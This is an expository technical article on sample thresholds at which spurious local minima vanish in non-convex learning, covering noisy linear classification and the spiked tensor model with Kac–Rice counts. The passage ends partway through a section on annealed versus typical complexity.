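# Do false local minima disappear with enough data? Sample thresholds for trivial landscapes in non-convex learning

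## Local minima, samples and what a trivial landscape is

Much of statistics and machine learning consists of choosing numbers, the parameters of a model, so that the model fits some data. The usual method is to define a loss, which measures how badly given parameters fit one data point, and look for the parameters that minimize the average loss. If the average loss is shaped like a bowl, any method that keeps moving downhill reaches the bottom. For many useful models, the average loss instead has several valleys of different depths, and a downhill method can end in one that is not the deepest. In some of these problems, the shallower valleys disappear once there are enough samples for each parameter, but in others they remain however much data there is.

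### Risk and critical points

Write n for the number of samples, d for the number of parameters and θ for the list of all d parameters, which is a point in d-dimensional space. If ℓ(θ; z) is the loss of θ on a data point z, the empirical risk is the average loss on the samples z₁, …, zₙ:

Rₙ(θ) = (1/n) [ℓ(θ; z₁) + … + ℓ(θ; zₙ)].

The population risk R(θ) is the expected value of this average, or the loss with unlimited data. A finite sample does not determine R, so in practice one minimises Rₙ instead. Most of the theory assumes that a true parameter vector θ₀, the signal, generated the data, and that the goal is to recover it.

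*The Landscape of Non-convex Empirical Risk with Degenerate Population Risk* (Li, Tang and Wakin, 2019) gives a one-parameter example. The signal is the number 1, and each sample consists of a random standard Gaussian number a and the measurement a². The loss of a guess x is ½(a²x² − a²)². Averaging over all possible a gives the population risk (3/2)(x² − 1)². The empirical risk is the same formula with the 3 replaced by the sample average of a⁴. Both curves have a hump at x = 0 and two equally deep valleys at x = 1 and x = −1, because squaring erases the sign. With one parameter, sampling changes only the vertical scale of this curve, but with many parameters it can also change the shape and create valleys that the population risk does not have.

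A critical point is a point where the gradient, the vector of the d partial derivatives, is zero. The eigenvalues of the Hessian, the d × d matrix of second derivatives, are the function's curvatures along d perpendicular directions. If all of them are positive at a critical point, the function increases in every direction and the point is a local minimum. The index of a critical point is its number of negative eigenvalues, each of which corresponds to a direction in which the function decreases. Musat and Boumal (2025), in *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too*, define a strict saddle as a critical point where the Hessian has at least one negative eigenvalue, which includes some local maxima. A spurious (or false) local minimum is a local minimum that is not global.

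Gradient descent starts at some point and repeats the step θ → θ − h∇Rₙ(θ), where ∇Rₙ is the gradient and h is a small positive number. The gradient is zero at a spurious minimum, so gradient descent stays there, and from nearby points the steps lead back to it. The rule uses only the local slope, which gives no information about deeper valleys elsewhere. For this reason, Mei, Bai and Montanari (2016) point out in *The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Non-convex Losses* that a proof that Rₙ is close to R everywhere does not by itself give a practical way to find the minimum.

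The landscape is the graph of the risk over all values of θ. It is trivial, or benign, when every local minimum is global and every other critical point is a strict saddle. Wang, Díaz and Jiang (2026) use this definition in *Benign population landscapes do not transfer to empirical risk minimization*. They describe the common way to prove that an empirical landscape is trivial, which is to prove it first for R, usually the easier one to analyse, and then show that the gradient and Hessian of Rₙ are close enough to those of R for the property to carry over.

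### An example on a circle

Take a single parameter, an angle θ, so that the landscape is a curve over a circle. Let the population risk be −cos θ, which is lowest at θ = 0, where the signal sits, and highest on the opposite side. Let sampling noise add a ripple with five waves, whose height shrinks like 1/√n, the usual rate for an average of n random terms:

f(θ) = −cos θ − n^(−1/2) cos 5θ.

Real noise would be random. A fixed ripple keeps the arithmetic exact. The derivative is sin θ + 5n^(−1/2) sin 5θ and, with s = sin θ, the identity sin 5θ = 16s⁵ − 20s³ + 5s turns it into

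f′(θ) = s [1 + 5n^(−1/2)(16s⁴ − 20s² + 5)].

The factor s is zero at 0° and 180° whatever n is. Any other critical point has to come from the bracket. The polynomial in it is lowest at s² = 5/8, where it equals −5/4, so the bracket never falls below 1 − 6.25/√n. This bound is positive when n exceeds 39.06. From n = 40 on, the only critical points are therefore the minimum at 0° and the maximum at 180°, exactly as for the population risk. For every n up to 39 the bracket changes sign and there are four spurious minima. At n = 25 the zeros fall on round angles:

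| Angle | f(θ) | Kind of critical point |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | −1.20 | global minimum |
| ±45° | −0.57 | local maximum |
| ±60° | −0.60 | spurious minimum |
| ±120° | 0.60 | local maximum |
| ±135° | 0.57 | spurious minimum |
| 180° | 1.20 | global maximum |

Gradient descent with small steps reaches 0° only if it starts within 45° of 0°, as one in four uniformly random starts do. All other starts end at ±60° or ±135°.

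At n = 25 the ripple is never higher than 0.2, while the population risk varies by 2 from top to bottom. But the ripple's slope reaches 5 × 0.2 = 1, which equals the steepest slope of the population risk. Noise creates false minima through its slope, so the proofs have to control gradients and Hessians as well as values.

At n = 40 the landscape is trivial, but near 52° its slope is about 85 times smaller than that of the population risk, so gradient descent moves very slowly there.

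### Many parameters

With d parameters, the noise can act in d directions, so its strength depends on d as well as on the number of samples n. Mei and colleagues prove, under conditions on the loss, that the gradients of Rₙ and R differ by at most about √(d log n / n) anywhere in a bounded region. If d is fixed and n grows, this bound goes to zero and the empirical landscape approaches the population one. If n and d grow together with the sample ratio α = n/d held constant, the bound does not shrink. In this second setting, called the proportional regime, α plays the role that n played on the circle.

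Since the samples are random, a landscape can be trivial for one dataset and not for another of the same size. The trivialization threshold is the sample ratio above which the landscape is trivial with probability tending to 1 as d grows. A constant threshold of α = 5, for example, would mean 5,000 samples for a thousand parameters and 5 million for a million. A threshold proportional to log d would double as d goes from a thousand to a million, since the natural logarithm of d goes from 6.9 to 13.8.

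### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Papers on the subject prove or test different things, sometimes under the same name.

1. Triviality: the empirical risk has no spurious minimum, and its other critical points are strict saddles.
2. Matching: the critical points of the empirical risk correspond one to one to those of the population risk, each with the same index.
3. Rate trivialization: local minima whose properties differ from one predicted set are exponentially unlikely.
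4. Success of gradient descent: from a random start, the method reaches a global minimum, or a point close to the signal, in a reasonable number of steps.

An empirical risk that matches the population risk has a trivial landscape if the population risk does, and otherwise has the same defects. According to *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026), Safran and Shamir showed in 2018 that the population risk has spurious minima for small two-layer networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, even when a network of the same kind generated the data.

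The landscape of Rₙ can be trivial even if its critical points don't match those of R one to one. The matching theorem of Mei and colleagues requires every eigenvalue of the population Hessian to stay away from zero near critical points. This fails in higher-dimensional versions of the squared-measurement problem, where the population risk has a sphere of saddles and is constant along it, so the Hessian has zero eigenvalues there. Li and colleagues showed that the local minima of Rₙ and R still correspond as long as the smallest eigenvalue stays away from zero, and that any saddles of Rₙ near saddles of R are strict. That is enough for triviality, even if the saddles don't pair up.

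*Topological trivialization in non-convex empirical risk minimization* (Montanari and Saeed, 2026) introduces rate trivialization. Above a certain α, all local minima within a region that excludes some badly behaved points have nearly the same summary statistics, such as training loss and distance from the signal. Montanari and Saeed expect that there is only one such minimum but do not prove it. Having several would matter little for estimation error, since any of them would be about as good as the best. Triviality does not imply rate trivialization, because the probability of a trivial landscape may tend to 1 slowly, while rate trivialization requires the probability of exceptions to be exponentially small.

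For almost every starting point, gradient descent does not converge to a strict saddle. Lee and colleagues proved this in 2016 for small fixed steps, and Musat and Boumal extended it to a method that adjusts its step size as it runs. So on a trivial landscape, if gradient descent converges, it almost always converges to a global minimum. The theorem does not limit how long this takes, though, and escaping some regions near a strict saddle can take exponentially many steps.

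The saddles must also be strict. On the curve x³, gradient descent from a small positive start converges to x = 0, although the function keeps falling for negative x. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, found flat saddles of this kind in tree tensor networks, models that combine their inputs pairwise or in small groups along a tree. They proved that every smallest-norm local minimum of the population risk is global. Yet these networks can represent parity (whether the number of ones in a string of bits is odd), a family of functions that gradient descent cannot learn in polynomial time. A saddle halfway to learning parity becomes exponentially flatter as the number of bits grows.

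Maillard, Bonnaire and Biroli (2026), in *Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes*, stress that bad minima may still exist where optimisation works well, so success does not imply a trivial landscape. A random start in high dimension has almost no overlap with the signal. The overlap q is the cosine of the angle between θ and θ₀, and for d = 1,000 it is typically about 0.03. Whether gradient descent succeeds depends on the kind of minimum it meets on its way from there. Those minima can become unstable and acquire a direction of descent towards the signal (through what random matrix theory calls a BBP transition) while bad minima remain elsewhere. Gradient descent then starts to work at a lower sample ratio than the trivialization threshold.

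### The origin of the word

The idea comes from the physics of disordered materials. In 2004 Fyodorov, in *Complexity of Random Energy Landscapes*, took a random function of N variables and added a quadratic bowl of adjustable steepness μ. He showed that the average number of critical points grows like e^(NΣ), where Σ, the complexity, is

Σ = ½(μ²/J² − 1) − ln(μ/J) for μ < J, and Σ = 0 for μ > J,

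with J measuring the curvature of the random part. At μ = J/2 the complexity is 0.32, which for a hundred variables means an average of some tens of trillions of critical points. At μ = J the exponential growth stops. According to the review *Exploring high-dimensional random landscapes* (2025), Fyodorov was the first to turn such a count into a problem about random matrices. The starting point is the Kac–Rice formula, an exact integral for the expected number of critical points of a random function. Because this complexity describes the average number (the annealed complexity), rare landscapes with very many critical points can inflate it above the value for a typical landscape (the quenched complexity).

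Fyodorov and Nadal (2012), in *Critical Behaviour of the Number of Minima of a Random Landscape*, then counted minima alone and found that their average number drops to about one once μ passes the critical value. The name "topology trivialization" appears in Fyodorov and Le Doussal (2013), *Topology trivialization and large deviations for the minimum*, which studies a random quadratic function on a sphere. The function has 2N critical points, but adding a random linear term of fixed strength leaves only one minimum and one maximum. They credit Cugliandolo and Dean with noticing this effect earlier. Fyodorov's lecture notes, *High-Dimensional Random Fields and Random Matrix Theory* (2013), describe trivialization as a drastic reduction in the number of stationary points. Work on learning has since narrowed the term. Montanari and Saeed reserve "topological trivialization" for matching, while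 Maillard and colleagues use it to mean the disappearance of the bad minima.

### What has to be settled for each problem

In a learning problem, the population risk corresponds to Fyodorov's bowl and sampling noise to the random function. More samples weaken the noise, so one would expect a critical sample ratio, analogous to the critical μ. Whether it exists depends on the population risk, since no amount of data removes a false minimum that the population risk already has. It also depends on the smoothness of the loss. Wang and colleagues prove that for one loss built from absolute values, the population landscape is trivial, but the probability of a false minimum in the empirical risk stays above a positive constant however large n becomes.

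Where a threshold exists, the next question is how it grows with d. Proofs that bound the noise uniformly over the parameter space, like that of Mei and colleagues, need n to be at least a constant times d log d. Montanari and Saeed show that a constant ratio n/d is enough for rate trivialization in a class of problems with Gaussian data. The logarithm may therefore come from the method of proof rather than from the landscape itself. The constant is harder to determine, because it can change with the loss, the label noise, the data distribution and the number of parameters beyond those the signal needs.

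## Noisy linear classification: when the average landscape carries over to the data

Mei and colleagues first proved the d log d guarantee in 2016, for the single problem of fitting a linear classifier to noisy labels. Two years later they turned the argument into general theorems.

### The problem, and data that defeat it

Each data point is a vector x of d features with a label y that is 0 or 1. The signal θ₀ sets the probability of a 1:

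P(y = 1 | x) = σ(θ₀·x), with σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

The function σ is the logistic sigmoid, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. For example, if θ₀·x = 1, the label is 1 about 73% of the time. The loss is the squared error (y − σ(θ·x))².

This loss lies between 0 and 1, so it cannot be convex over the whole space unless it is constant. The usual alternative, the logistic loss, is convex, so its risk has no spurious minima on any dataset. But it grows without limit on a badly mislabelled point, while the squared error never exceeds 1. The squared error of a sigmoid is also common in neural networks, where the logistic loss would not make the risk convex either.

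*Exponentially many local minima for single neurons* (Auer, Herbster and Warmuth) constructs n examples in d dimensions for which the squared-error risk has at least ⌊n/d⌋^d local minima. With one parameter w, an example with feature x and a target strictly between 0 and 1 produces a dip in the risk at the value of w that reproduces the target. Far from the dip, the example's loss is nearly constant. If the features have very different sizes, the dips are far apart and each remains when the losses are added. Spreading the examples over d axes then gives n/d dips per axis, and every combination of dips, one from each axis, is a local minimum, so ten examples in two dimensions give 25 local minima.

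The count is about α^d, where α is the sample ratio, so more samples per parameter mean more false minima in this construction. All the targets are equal although the features differ, so no single θ₀ explains them. If one drew new samples from the same list of examples, the population risk would have all these minima too. Auer and colleagues also proved that every local minimum is global if some θ fits every example exactly. They left open whether natural data could produce exponentially many minima.

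### The guarantee

Mei and colleagues exclude such data with four kinds of assumption:

- The label model above is correct and σ is known.
- σ is strictly increasing and has bounded first, second and third derivatives.
- The features have mean zero, tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, and some variation in every direction.
- The search stays within a ball of fixed radius r around the origin, and θ₀ lies well inside it. The ball is needed because the risk flattens out as θ grows, and its gradient tends to zero there.

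Under these assumptions, for a failure probability δ chosen in advance, there is a constant C, independent of n and d, such that the following hold with probability at least 1 − δ when n ≥ C d log d. The empirical risk has exactly one local minimum θ̂ in the ball. Gradient descent with a small enough fixed step comes within a distance e of θ̂ in a number of steps that is proportional to log(1/e) and does not depend on n or d. The distance from θ̂ to the signal is at most C√(d log n / n), while the best possible rate is √(d/n).

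The 2016 paper allows any starting point in the ball. The journal version, *The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Nonconvex Losses* (Mei, Bai and Montanari, 2018), requires the starting point to be within 2r/3 of the signal and the signal's length to be at most r/3. Every point within 2r/3 of the signal then lies inside the ball, so a path that keeps getting closer to the signal cannot leave the ball.

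The sample requirement is within a constant and a logarithmic factor of the minimum, because no method can estimate θ₀ from fewer than d binary labels.

### The population risk

The proof starts with unlimited data. Averaging over the labels, the gradient of the population risk is

∇R(θ) = 2 E[(σ(θ·x) − σ(θ₀·x)) σ′(θ·x) x].

Its component along the line from the signal to θ is found by taking the product with θ − θ₀:

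(θ − θ₀)·∇R(θ) = 2 E[(σ(θ·x) − σ(θ₀·x)) σ′(θ·x) (θ·x − θ₀·x)].

Because σ is increasing, σ′ is positive and the first and last factors always have the same sign. So every x makes a non-negative contribution, and the risk never falls as one moves away from the signal.

To get a lower bound, Mei and colleagues discard every x for which θ·x or θ₀·x is large, because σ is nearly flat there. On the rest, σ′ is at least some L > 0, and the expression is at least 2L² times the average of ((θ − θ₀)·x)². Since the features vary in every direction, the expression is at least T‖θ − θ₀‖² for some T > 0. The population gradient then has length at least T‖θ − θ₀‖, so it vanishes only at the signal. T depends on r and the tails of the features, but not on d. The bound holds even if the features take only finitely many values.

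Near the signal θ₀ the gradient is small, so the proof uses the Hessian instead. At θ₀ the Hessian is 2E[σ′(θ₀·x)² xxᵀ], whose eigenvalues are all positive. Elsewhere it has a second term, containing σ″, that can be negative but is small close to θ₀. So for some ρ > 0 and κ > 0, every eigenvalue is at least κ within distance ρ of θ₀.

### From the population to the sample

The next step is to bound the difference between ∇Rₙ and ∇R at every θ in the ball simultaneously. At one fixed θ and along one fixed direction, the difference is an average of n independent terms, and the chance that it exceeds t is at most about e^(−cnt²) for some constant c. To cover all directions, it is enough to check a grid of 6^d of them. To cover all positions in the ball, one places a grid of at most (3r/ε)^d points, so that every θ is within ε of a grid point. Adding up the failure probabilities gives at most

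(18r/ε)^d · e^(−cnt²),

which is small once t is larger than a constant times √(d log(18r/ε) / n).

The proof bounds the change in the gradient between a grid point and its neighbours by the grid spacing ε times the average squared length of a feature vector, which is about d. To keep this change no larger than √(d/n), ε has to be about 1/√(dn). This choice introduces the logarithm by turning log(18r/ε) into log(18r√(dn)), while the grid of directions contributes only a constant log 6 per dimension.

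The table gives the numbers for standard Gaussian features and r = 2. It uses the constants in the 2016 proof. The proof gives only an upper limit of 64 for one of them, so the table uses 64.

| | d = 1,000 | d = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Samples at α = 20 | 20,000 | 20 million |
| Grid spacing ε at α = 20 | 0.00022 | 0.00000022 |
| log(18r/ε) at α = 20 | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| α at which the gradient error bound falls below 1 | about 152,000 | about 217,000 |

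For d = 1,000 and α = 20, the grid has about 10^4429 positions, each combined with 10^778 directions. The last row shows how loose the constants are. The population gradient is never longer than 1 in these units, so the error bound must fall below 1 before it can rule out, at any point, that sampling noise cancels the gradient. That takes 152 million samples for a thousand parameters.

The same argument applies to the Hessian, with an error of the same order. It needs a finer grid because how much the Hessian changes with θ depends on the cube of the feature vector's length.

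### Why only one minimum is left

Suppose n is large enough that the gradients of the empirical and population risks differ by at most Tρ/4, and their Hessians by at most κ/2, everywhere in the ball. At a distance of ρ/2 or more from the signal θ₀, the population risk rises away from θ₀ with slope at least Tρ/2. The empirical risk therefore rises with slope at least Tρ/4, so it has no critical point there. It also has no local minimum on the edge of the ball, since a small step from the edge towards θ₀ stays inside the ball and lowers the risk.

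Within ρ of the signal θ₀, every eigenvalue of the empirical Hessian is at least κ/2, so the empirical risk is strongly convex there and has at most one minimum. A continuous function on a closed ball has a lowest point, so there is exactly one. Far from the signal, each gradient descent step shrinks the distance to θ₀ by a constant factor. Once inside the ball, the steps converge to the minimum θ̂.

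The error rate follows from the same curvature, which gives ‖θ̂ − θ₀‖ ≤ 4‖∇Rₙ(θ₀)‖/κ. The right-hand side involves the noise only at θ₀. Mei and colleagues bound it with the uniform result, which brings in a log n factor, but a bound at a single point needs no grid of positions and would be of order √(d/n).

The journal version applies the same reasoning to any loss whose gradient and Hessian have well-behaved noise and whose Hessian changes smoothly with θ. It also requires that wherever the gradient of the population risk R is shorter than some ε, every eigenvalue of the Hessian is at least some η away from zero, which makes the critical points isolated and non-degenerate. If n is at least a constant times d log n, where the constant grows as ε and η shrink, the critical points of Rₙ and R match one to one with the same index, and matched points are at most a constant times √(d log n /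 n)/η apart.

Estimating the centres of two equally likely Gaussian clouds from their mixture is a problem with several minima. Swapping the labels of the clouds leaves the fit unchanged, so the population risk has two global minima, with a saddle where both estimated centres sit halfway between the true ones. For n ≥ C d log d, where C depends on the distance between the clouds, the empirical risk has exactly two local minima in a ball around this saddle, and swapping the labels turns one into the other.

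If the signal has only s non-zero entries, the number of samples can be much smaller than d. Mei and colleagues add a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the parameters, which favours vectors with many zeros. For bounded features, they prove that the penalised classification risk has a unique local minimum when n is at least a constant times s log² d. They also ran this method on gene-expression data from 62 tissue samples, 40 of them from colon tumours, with 2,000 genes each. Runs from different random starts converged to one another, as expected with a single minimum.

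### What the simulations found

To test how many samples the classifier needs in practice, Mei and colleagues drew Gaussian features and a signal of length 3. For each pair of n and d, they generated 100 datasets and ran gradient descent on each from 10 random starts for 10,000 steps. They counted a dataset as a success if the 10 end points had a spread of at most 0.01. For each d, the success rate rose quickly from 0 to 1 as n increased.

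In the 2016 paper, the curves for different d fell on top of each other when plotted against n/(d log d), and became steeper as d grew. The journal version describes them as crossing. Both present this as a sign of a sharp threshold at roughly d log d samples, though the journal version calls its existence an open question. The evidence for the logarithm is fairly weak, since log d increases by only 30% from d = 100 to d = 400. Many of the failed runs also ended on the edge of the ball, so they don't show that there were false minima in the interior.

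The problem is easier when the signal has length 1, because the sigmoid is nearly linear over the relevant range. At α = 20, gradient descent converged exponentially and at about the same speed for every d tested. The averages exclude the top and bottom 5% of runs because a few runs still failed to find the common minimum. Even so, 20 samples per parameter were usually enough, whereas the constants in the proof require more than 150,000.

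### Population risks with flat directions

The journal version of Mei and colleagues has a second theorem for population risks whose Hessian has zero eigenvalues at some critical points. This theorem matches only the local minima. Like the condition of Li and colleagues, its condition concerns only the smallest eigenvalue, which must be at least η or at most −η wherever the population gradient is shorter than ε. When the smallest eigenvalue is at most −η, the others may be zero.

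This is enough because the smallest eigenvalue varies continuously with θ, so it stays on one side of the gap throughout each connected piece of the region with small gradients. If the gradients of Rₙ and R differ by at most ε/2 and their Hessians by at most η/2, the two risks have the same number of local minima, zero or one, in each piece. In a piece where the smallest eigenvalue is negative, the empirical Hessian still has an eigenvalue below −η/2, so any critical point there is a strict saddle.

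Li and colleagues mainly add a way to handle symmetric problems. When the unknown is a low-rank matrix written as UUᵀ, rotating the columns of U leaves the matrix unchanged, so even the global minima have flat directions and the condition fails. They treat all rotated copies of U as a single point, which removes those directions.

In two of Li and colleagues' experiments, the signal x is (1, −1), so there are two unknowns. In one, each measurement is the square of a random weighted sum of the entries of x. In the other, it is a random weighted sum of the entries of the matrix xxᵀ. With 3 samples, the plotted empirical risks have spurious local minima. With 10, the local minima matched those of the population risk much more often, though they report no frequencies. In the matrix problem, the empirical risk also had extra saddles, even with 1,000 samples, so in general only the minima can be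 matched. A third experiment fits an 8 × 8 matrix of rank 3 with one of rank 2. The distance between the local minima of the empirical and population risks, averaged over 100 trials, fell as the number of samples rose. None of the experiments varies the number of unknowns within a problem, so they don't show how the required number of samples grows with d.

For squared measurements, their proof requires d²/n + √(d/n) to be at most 0.0118, up to logarithmic factors. For a thousand unknowns that means about 113 million samples, and the number grows like d² for large d. Li and colleagues call this requirement an artefact of the technique. The empirical risk contains fourth powers of Gaussian variables, so a few unusually large measurements can make its Hessian very different from the population Hessian. The proof doesn't allow large differences in either direction, even though overestimating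 the curvature at a minimum does no harm.

### What uniform closeness cannot settle

The constants in these theorems are either unspecified or, as in the table, far too large to predict when a real dataset is big enough. The theorems also do not establish a threshold, because they show that d log d samples suffice, up to a constant, but not whether false minima exist with fewer. They require smooth losses. A loss with corners does not have a Hessian everywhere, and false minima can then persist at any sample size.

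Uniform closeness of the gradients is enough to guarantee a good estimate, and the guarantee can be independent of the dimension. Foster, Sekhari and Sridharan (2018), in *Uniform Convergence of Gradients for Non-Convex Learning and Optimization*, showed for the same classifier that the population risk at any θ exceeds its minimum by at most a constant times ‖∇Rₙ(θ)‖, plus a constant over √n. Any point where the empirical gradient is small is therefore nearly optimal, even if there are several such points or d is larger than n. But the constants depend on the lengths of the feature vectors and on the smallest slope of σ over all possible values of θ·x. A Gaussian feature vector with d = 1,000 has length about 32, and the logistic sigmoid's slope at 32 is about 10^(−14). The dimension-free bound is therefore useful for features of bounded length, but not for the Gaussian features used in most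 of the exact threshold calculations.

When n is a fixed multiple of d, the error bound for the gradient is of order √(log d / α), which grows with d. With the constants used above and α = 20, the bound is about 74 for a thousand parameters and 93 for a million, while the population gradient is at most 1. Even without the logarithm, the error would stay constant as d grows and would give only upper bounds on how far a minimum is from the signal, as Montanari and Saeed point out. They show that a constant ratio suffices for rate trivialization with Gaussian data by counting the local minima directly with the Kac–Rice formula.

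## Estimating a hidden tensor: how local minima are counted

Counting false minima can show whether they exist at a constant number of samples per parameter. The count is simplest when the risk is a Gaussian random function, as it is when recovering a vector from a noisy tensor. That problem still has false minima at every fixed number of samples per parameter. The method also extends to risks that are averages over data points.

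### The problem

A tensor of order k is an array of numbers with k indices. A matrix has order 2, and a d × d × d cube of numbers has order 3. In the spiked tensor problem, the signal is a vector v with d entries and length 1. For k = 3, the observed tensor Y has the entries

Y_abc = λ v_a v_b v_c + noise,

where λ is the strength of the signal. Ben Arous, Mei and colleagues (2017), in *The landscape of the spiked tensor model*, analyse this problem for every k ≥ 3, as a simplified version of the many tasks in which one has to extract information from a noisy array.

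A guess θ is also a vector of length 1. Its fit x is the sum of Y_abc θ_a θ_b θ_c over all a, b and c. The noise is Gaussian, scaled so that the fit of any fixed guess has variance 1/(2d). The squared error between Y and λ times the tensor built from θ equals a constant minus 2λx, so least squares is equivalent to minimising the risk −x. The population risk is −λq^k, where q = θ·v is the overlap.

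The guesses form a sphere, with v at the north pole and the points with q = 0 on the equator. In high dimensions, almost all of the sphere's area lies close to the equator. The population risk has no false minimum, so any false minimum must come from the noise. For k = 3 the population risk falls steadily from the south pole to the north pole, and for k = 4 it has two equally deep minima, at v and −v.

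The signal strength plays the part of the sample size. Suppose one has N independent copies of the tensor, each with signal strength β and with noise whose size does not depend on d. Averaging the copies divides the noise by √N, and rescaling the result to the standard noise level gives

λ² = β²N/(2d).

So λ² is proportional to N/d, and a fixed λ corresponds to a fixed number of copies per parameter.

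### The Kac–Rice formula

Take a random smooth function L of one variable. Near a critical point where the second derivative is c, the slope lies between −ε and ε on an interval of length about 2ε/|c|. The total length of all such intervals, divided by 2ε, is therefore the sum of 1/|c| over the critical points. Weighting each place by |L″| cancels the factor 1/|c|, so that every critical point counts once. As ε shrinks, the chance that the slope at a given place lies within ε of zero, divided by 2ε, becomes the probability density of the slope at zero. This gives the expected number of critical points as an integral over all places of

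(density of L′ at zero) × (average of |L″| given that L′ = 0).

For example, let L(s) = a cos s + b sin s on a circle, where a and b are independent standard Gaussians. This wave always has one maximum and one minimum. At every s, the slope is a standard Gaussian, with density 1/√(2π) at zero. The second derivative is another standard Gaussian, independent of the slope, with average absolute value √(2/π). The product of this density and this average is 1/π, and integrating it over the circle's length 2π gives 2, the correct number of critical points.

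In d dimensions, the gradient replaces the slope, and the absolute determinant of the Hessian replaces |L″|, because the region where all components of the gradient are small has a volume inversely proportional to it:

E[number of critical points] = ∫ p_θ(0) · E[ |det Hess L(θ)| given ∇L(θ) = 0 ] dθ.

Here p_θ(0) is the density of the gradient at zero. To count only the minima, we include the determinant only when all eigenvalues of the Hessian are positive. The formula is exact, but the average of a large random determinant is hard to compute. The problem is tractable because only the average's exponential growth rate matters, and this depends on the overall distribution of the eigenvalues.

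### The count for the tensor

Because the noise has no preferred direction, all guesses with the same overlap q are statistically alike. The gradient is also independent of the fit and of the Hessian, so requiring it to be zero does not change the average determinant. Four quantities then contribute a factor exponential in d.

The guesses at overlap q form a smaller sphere of radius √(1 − q²), whose area shrinks like (1 − q²)^(d/2).

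Along the sphere, the noise gives each component of the gradient a variance of k/(2d). The signal adds a slope of size kλq^(k−1)√(1 − q²) towards v. The noise has to cancel this slope at a critical point, so the density of the gradient at zero contains the factor exp(−d·kλ²q^(2k−2)(1 − q²)).

The fit x is Gaussian with mean λq^k and variance 1/(2d), which gives a factor exp(−d(x − λq^k)²).

The Hessian is the sum of three matrices. The noise contributes a symmetric Gaussian matrix whose eigenvalues, in suitable units, have a semicircular density on the interval from −2 to 2. The curvature of the sphere adds the same number, t = x√(2k/(k − 1)), to every eigenvalue. The signal changes the curvature in a single direction, which does not affect the growth rate of the determinant. That rate is Φ(t), the average of log|s + t| when s follows the semicircular density. It equals t²/4 − ½ when t is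 between −2 and 2, and is smaller than t²/4 − ½ outside that interval.

Three constants remain: the area of the whole sphere, the normalisation of the gradient's density and the scale of the Hessian. As d grows, the first shrinks and the second grows faster than exponentially, but these two effects cancel, and together the three constants reduce to (e(k − 1))^(d/2). The logarithm of the expected number of critical points with overlap q and fit x, divided by d, is then

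Σ(q, x) = ½[1 + log(k − 1)] + ½ log(1 − q²) − kλ²q^(2k−2)(1 − q²) − (x − λq^k)² + Φ(t).

Ben Arous and colleagues prove this for fixed λ as d grows, along with a version for local minima. At a local minimum, the whole semicircle must lie above zero, so t must be at least 2. Points that fit poorly cannot be minima, because the sphere's curvature does not raise the eigenvalues enough.

### Why false minima stay at the equator

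At q = 0, every term that contains λ is zero. The complexity of all critical points is then ½ log(k − 1), which is 0.347 for k = 3. For minima, the largest value is at t = 2, where the formula gives

½ log(k − 1) − (k − 2)/k.

For k = 3 this is 0.0132. Up to factors that vary more slowly than an exponential, a problem with 1,000 parameters has about 10^150 critical points near the equator, of which about 560,000 are minima. With 10,000 parameters there are about 10^57 minima. None of these numbers depends on λ. The most common minima have t = 2, so their smallest Hessian eigenvalues are close to zero.

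The signal could remove these minima by tilting the landscape or bending it downwards at the equator. The risk −λq^k has slope −kλq^(k−1) and curvature −k(k − 1)λq^(k−2), and for k ≥ 3 both vanish at q = 0. *Complex energy landscapes in spiked-tensor and simple glassy models* (Ros, Ben Arous and colleagues, 2018) isolated this effect by keeping the noise of an order-3 tensor and changing only the power of q in the signal term. Its methods come from statistical physics and are not fully rigorous.

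| Signal term in the risk | Effect at the equator | Strength r above which no false minima remain |
|---|---|---|
| −rq | slope | 1.22 |
| −rq²/2 | curvature | 2.06 |
| −rq³/3 | none | no finite value |

With a linear term, the band of latitudes that contains minima moves towards the north pole as r grows, then shrinks to a single minimum. With a quadratic term, the band stays at the equator, but the Hessian at each minimum eventually gains one negative eigenvalue through a BBP transition, and the corresponding eigenvector points partly towards the signal. A cubic term gives the spiked tensor problem with r = 3λ, and the minima on the equator remain at any finite r.

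Away from the equator, the signal adds a curvature in one direction. For k = 3 this curvature is −√12 λq(1 − q²), in units where the semicircle ends at ±2. Once its magnitude exceeds 1, an eigenvalue drops below the semicircle and minima become exponentially rarer. By the formula for minima, the edge of the band is at q ≈ 0.43/λ for large λ. For general k, Ben Arous and colleagues show that the band's width is proportional to λ^(−1/(k−2)).

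Outside the band, the complexity of minima is negative except possibly at one overlap, where it is exactly zero. That overlap appears when λ reaches

λ_c = √[(k − 1)^(k−1) / (2k(k − 2)^(k−2))],

which is 0.816 for k = 3. At λ_c a minimum with overlap 0.71 appears, and at λ = 3 its overlap has risen to 0.99. At first the deepest minima on the equator are still lower, so even a perfect optimiser would return a useless answer. The calculations of Ros and colleagues put the change at r ≈ 2.56, or λ ≈ 0.85. If each copy has signal strength β = 1, this corresponds to about 1.5 copies per parameter. From there on, the global minimum is close to the signal, but exponentially many false minima remain.

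### How strong the signal would have to be

A random start has an overlap of order 1/√d, so it lies outside the band of false minima if λ is at least a constant times d^((k−2)/2). Ben Arous and colleagues offer this as a heuristic explanation of an earlier theorem, which guarantees that power iteration (repeatedly multiplying the tensor by the current guess) succeeds from the same order of λ. This corresponds to N of order d^(k−1) copies, or d² for an order-3 tensor.

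Other methods work with weaker signals. For even k, unfolding the tensor into a large matrix and taking its leading singular vector works once λ is of order d^((k−2)/4), and more elaborate algorithms extend this to odd k. For k = 3, this threshold corresponds to N of order d^1.5. As of 2017, no polynomial-time algorithm was known for weaker signals, although the global minimum is informative once N is of order d.

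Minima can remain inside the band even when the algorithm starts outside it. The Kac–Rice formula holds for every λ, so it also applies when λ grows with d. For k = 3 and large λ, the expected number of minima in the band is roughly the number that noise alone would create, times the fraction of the sphere the band covers. When d = 10,000 and λ = 10,000, or 100√d, the band covers about 0.3% of the sphere, which reduces 10^57 minima to about 10^55. To bring the expected number below one, λ would have to grow exponentially with d, roughly like e^(0.0132d). By this count, no polynomial number of copies makes the landscape trivial for this problem, although d² copies are enough for a simple local method to succeed.

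### Average and typical numbers

The formula gives the logarithm of an average, the annealed complexity. What it implies about a single dataset depends on its sign.

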